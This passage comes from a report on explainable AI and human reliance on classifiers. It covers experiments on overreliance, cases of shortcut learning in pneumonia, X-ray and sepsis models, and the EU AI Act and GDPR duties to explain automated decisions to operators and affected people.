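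In a second experiment, nine people saw Shapley attributions instead of confidence scores. At every level of confidence, they switched about as often as people with no extra information. Nine people are too few to show that attributions have no effect, but the difference between this group and the group who saw confidence scores, also nine people, was statistically significant.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked at *when* people see an output. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing. The table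 gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, people chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when they saw the suggestion at once, a fairly small standardised difference of 0.36. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay. It also can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation.

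Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to catch the fewest mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted most. A hospital that chooses between two displays by asking doctors which one they prefer could therefore pick the worse one. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, cognitive forcing significantly helped people who enjoy mental effort but did not significantly help the others.

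### Clinicians and a biased classifier

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without help and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

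Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. With the models it changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
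|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased models by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would not undo all the damage. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

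A smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit from adding a saliency map. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and the map. Only the increase from adding the prediction was significant.

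### Results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

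The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, people made it worse, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
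| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, although the pooled experiments did not test this directly. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to the results. That comparison is mostly between different experiments, so a benefit on some tasks could have been cancelled out by harm on others. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that also found no added benefit from explanations beyond that of seeing a prediction.

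Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. These results largely agree with the older ones, but the new analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about a hospital's tumour classifier.

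Unlike the old analysis, the new one found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations. The researchers call this result exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch mistakes. It measures the gain over people working alone, which can rise just because people follow a strong system more often, as in the example of the 80 correct outputs.

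### When explanations help

Some experiments report better decisions with explanations, but their design can make the benefit hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that all the advice in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* was correct, so overreliance was impossible and anything that made people follow the advice more would have improved their accuracy.

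The book review task in Bansal and colleagues' study is better evidence. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. On that task, most of the classifier's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the classifier less, though they say other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

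Examples may also be more useful than highlighted variables. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people classified either rows of personal data or short texts. Some worked alone, and others had an AI's advice with either a saliency explanation or similar cases. Only the similar cases improved overall performance. On the personal data, people with saliency explanations did worse than people with no AI. One plausible reason is that judging whether a variable deserves its weight takes more knowledge than seeing whether two cases are alike.

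Contradictions are also easy to notice. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong outputs. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. It adds that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict.

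In most of these cases, people seem to have been able to check something for themselves. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether a person can verify a claim than on whether there is an explanation. An official can check a stated reason against the claimant's file. A bright patch on a heatmap shows a doctor which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but she still has to interpret the X-ray herself to know whether the diagnosis is right.

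People may not check an AI's suggestion even when they can. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and whenever it was wrong, the list left out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants could compare the list with the picture, but those who saw the suggestion at once usually accepted the wrong ingredient. Making them think first helped somewhat. A designer therefore has to consider both how easy a mistake is to find and whether the operator has a reason to look for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

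### How many explanation methods get tested on people

Most new explanation methods probably never go through an experiment like these. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests on people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported such tests.

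The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation", but not for "user study", the term Bansal and colleagues use in their abstract. It would also have missed papers that report an experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would have tested their methods on people. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. That survey covered far fewer papers, but its figure is probably closer to the true share for those conferences.

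Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many tests only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was clearly worse. Such questions measure opinions, and in the meal experiment people's opinions were a poor guide to their performance. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, research on doctors who use language models has mostly checked whether the diagnoses are correct and neglected how the explanations influence the doctors.

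### From paid volunteers to trained operators

Random assignment makes these experiments good at comparing displays, but many participants had little reason to care about the answers. Buçinca and colleagues used meals because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. They removed 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

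A trained operator may notice mistakes that a volunteer would miss, and she is responsible for the outcome. She may also have used the system for years, and a fifteen-minute task can't show whether that teaches her its weaknesses or leads her to stop checking it. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, but a radiologist may wait months to find out and may never hear about the patients she sent home.

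Time pressure is largely untested in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues made people wait at least ten seconds before submitting each answer, to encourage attention. An operator with a queue of patients has reason to hurry, and she might give a careless first answer just to see the classifier's. Jabbour and colleagues tested working clinicians, but in a survey with written cases, where they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

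How often the AI is right may matter as much as who is using it. In the experiments on reviews, logic questions, incomes, meals and cars, the AI was right between 65 and 84 percent of the time. The flags in the specimen message are right only 15 percent of the time, and a doctor who has just followed up a long run of false alarms may start to ignore them. Ignoring a correct flag would be underreliance, and experiments in which most of the advice is right can't show how often doctors would do this.

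## Failures in use and what operators had been told

In the experiments with operators, the researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had chosen them. Hospitals and banks don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so a fault in a classifier can go unnoticed for years. In each of the four cases below, someone eventually found a problem, and how they found it matters as much as the problem.

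### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

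The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had been saving them.

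Nobody checked whether the neural network had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues write that it certainly had, but Caruana (2017) says "probably" in slides from a later talk. The team could have dealt with asthma by removing the variable or retraining the network without asthmatics, but they held the network back because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt, intensive care, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern but had a coefficient for it that anyone could find and change.

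Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom died. They used a model that gives each variable a curve instead of a single coefficient and adds a few terms for pairs of variables:

log(odds of death) = *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The model has 56 terms, and a doctor can look at a graph of each one. It was also the most accurate of the models tested, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

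In the graphs, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause for the last two, since such patients may also get care earlier, but had not confirmed it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain. A readable companion model can therefore expose a fault in an opaque one, but it can't show that there are no others.

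Testing the network on held-out records would not have exposed the asthma fault, because asthmatics did well in those records too. Records from other hospitals would probably not have helped either, if those hospitals also sent asthmatics to intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a talk by Caruana (2022), describes the unrepaired model as correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, and wrong only for a doctor deciding what care to give. A hospital can delete the asthma curve or ask experts to redraw it, but the new curve will depend on medical judgement, because the records can't show what would have happened to the same patients at home.

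### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health and from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside X-rays of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

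A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had these results on new images:

| Source of test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images than on either set alone, which would be strange if it used only the lungs. In the combined set, it could improve its score by recognising the hospital, because roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and roughly eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them, gives an AUC of 0.861.

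A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two sources. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in disease rates was the cause. They drew new samples in which 5 percent of all patients had pneumonia, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals used for training. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 99 times the NIH's, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network's score on the ordinary test therefore improved while its ability to recognise pneumonia in Indiana got worse.

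A hospital that trains a network only on its own images can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

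The evidence from Indiana is limited because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. In two of the study's five comparisons between hospitals, the drop in performance was not statistically significant.

The COVID-19 networks that relied on side markers had a more extreme version of this fault. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built them for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), in the same way as several published systems. The 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any feature that separated the sources also separated the classes. In one pair of images, swapping the side markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million.

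Neither using simpler models nor training networks on positive and negative images from a single region of Spain reduced the loss of performance at new hospitals, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the networks trained on the Spanish images to be safer. They also found that testing on outside images can overstate how well a network generalizes. The networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, and this shortcut still worked on the outside images because the positions differed there in a similar way. Saliency maps had drawn the researchers' attention to the shoulders, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the predicted odds that it was positive.

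Both teams built their networks for research, so neither study shows harm to a patient.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018. It recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if it is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

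Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model flagged a third of the stays with sepsis and 17 percent of those without. In 1,000 stays, that means about 23 correct alerts, 158 false ones and 47 missed cases. By the odds formula for alarms, an alert only doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas the imaginary tumour classifier's alarm multiplied the odds of a tumour by 18.

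The difference came mainly from what each side counted as a correct prediction, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

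The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by treating her order as a sign of one. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Hospitals relied every day on a model with this shortcut. Unlike a side marker, the shortcut works at any hospital where doctors order antibiotics, but the resulting prediction reflects what the doctor already suspects.

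The model was a logistic regression, the most readable kind of model in this report, but Epic kept it proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the Michigan researchers raised concerns about this. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came from secrecy. A doctor who had seen a coefficient for antibiotics would have had good reason to ask whether the model could warn her of anything she didn't already know.

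*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUC in outside tests. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

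Some evidence also favours the model. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. A model with a poor AUC can still produce this result, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not what nurses and pharmacists do after an alert, and even a mediocre alert may help if it prompts busy staff to check a patient again.

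In 2022 Epic released a second version. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and can be tuned to a hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

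| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, and its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions from before clinicians had acted. The new version is a large set of trees, which is much harder to read than the old logistic regression, so the more opaque model was better in this case. It still needs local checks, because a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 when 14 suited its own patients would miss many more cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood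 count was available, when Epic considers the scores unreliable. Doctors should know that they can't rely on the model to warn them about these patients.

The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The fourth case concerns credit, and the person judged found the problem. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good.

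CK took her case to the Austrian data protection authority and then through several courts. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation. The court did not decide whether the refusal was a mistake. The agency might have used a wrong fact about her, given a correct one too much weight, or assessed something the good score did not cover. Without an explanation, she could not tell which of these to challenge.

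### How the faults came to light

In the three medical cases, testing on more data of the same kind missed the fault because the test data shared it. The pneumonia records all reflected the same care for asthmatics, the mixed X-rays all came from the same two hospitals, and Epic used the same definition of sepsis for its test and training cases. The fault was exposed in a different way each time.

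Doctors spotted the asthma pattern in a readable model only because they knew that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. If the model had given a slightly wrong weight to a blood test, a doctor could have read the graph and found nothing odd. Testing on outside data doesn't require that kind of insight, and it revealed a problem with the X-ray networks before anyone knew the cause. Saliency maps then suggested the cause, and edited images confirmed it. In the sepsis case, new data from another hospital would not have been enough if the evaluators had kept Epic's definition. They also had to ask what the labels meant and when a warning would still be useful.

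None of the classifiers above failed because of too little testing. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanation tools before using such systems. Their study supports a more modest rule, because the maps alone did not show which features were improper.

People often illustrate shortcuts with another story, about a network that the US Army supposedly trained to find camouflaged tanks. It seemed to work perfectly until someone realised that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story. In some, the cue is the time of day or the way the film was developed, and in others the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. Several people searched for more than five years without finding a primary source. The story probably began at a conference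 in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a question about research whose photographs had in fact avoided the problem.

The same page traces a related story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but LIME's inventors had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

The documented cases are better evidence that classifiers use shortcuts than the tank story is, but they can't show how common shortcuts are. Researchers wrote about these systems because they found something wrong. Classifiers that work as intended get fewer papers, and faults that nobody has looked for go unreported. To estimate a rate, someone would have to examine a random sample of the systems in use, all in the same way. The repeated tests of the first Epic model come closer to this than a single case does, but they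 all concern one product.

### What hospitals can read before they buy

Epic's customers had an information sheet that listed an AUC. The AUC was accurate for Epic's definition of sepsis, but a doctor would naturally have taken it to mean that the model could warn her in time. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's own results on the second version of the model. They add that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

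Public documents for approved medical devices often leave out information that a hospital needs. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) read the summaries for 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of the devices, the only studies used data collected before the study began. The summaries for 93 reported no test at more than one site, and 59 did not say how many patients the test included. Among those that did, the median was 300 patients. Only 17 summaries mentioned results for different groups of patients.

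By the rule of three, even a test with no errors on 300 patients would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent for patients like those at the test site. A hospital could not write the specimen message about a flagged scan from such a summary and would need to collect most of the figures itself.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents of 14 radiology products approved in Europe against a long list of questions about data, testing and limits. The median product got 29 percent of the available points, and the best got 61 percent. Information about training data and about when not to use the product was often missing. Both reviews cover only public documents. Manufacturers may give customers more information under contract, and the documents may have improved since, but patients and outside researchers have only the public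 version.

### Duties to operators

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to tell operators much more. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the foreseeable conditions in which the system could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, but the article does not require anyone to explain the parameters. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with the kind of evidence behind the specimen message.

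Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In the experiments with operators, people who were free to reject a wrong output often accepted it anyway, so the power to override a system does not ensure that an operator will use it well.

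Neither article applies yet. An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Providers and users must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

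### Duties to the person judged

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people like CK the right to ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, if an organisation based those decisions on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must clearly set out the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers credit assessment but not most medical devices, so few patients could use it to learn why a classifier had flagged a scan.

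The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than those of Articles 13 and 14. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and a company might argue that the right it grants has little effect until the other rules for those systems apply.

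EU data protection law already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, so CK did not need the AI Act. Under the ruling in her case, C-203/22, this means the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It does not have to publish its algorithm. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against hers, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises.

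The judgment also holds that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggests that a company might instead tell the person how much different data about her would have changed the result. That is close to the "smallest change" question, which a company can answer even for a network that nobody understands. The ruling therefore does not force lenders to use readable models, although such models would make compliance easier.

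American law requires something narrower. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation makes no exception for opaque models. According to its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. She may therefore learn that her debts were too high but not how much lower they would have to be.

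These rights let an applicant like CK demand to know how the agency reached its verdict. The clerk who has to refuse her has no such rights and may not know how often such verdicts are wrong. Until Article 13 applies to credit systems in December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige an agency like Dun & Bradstreet to tell a phone company how accurate its assessments are.
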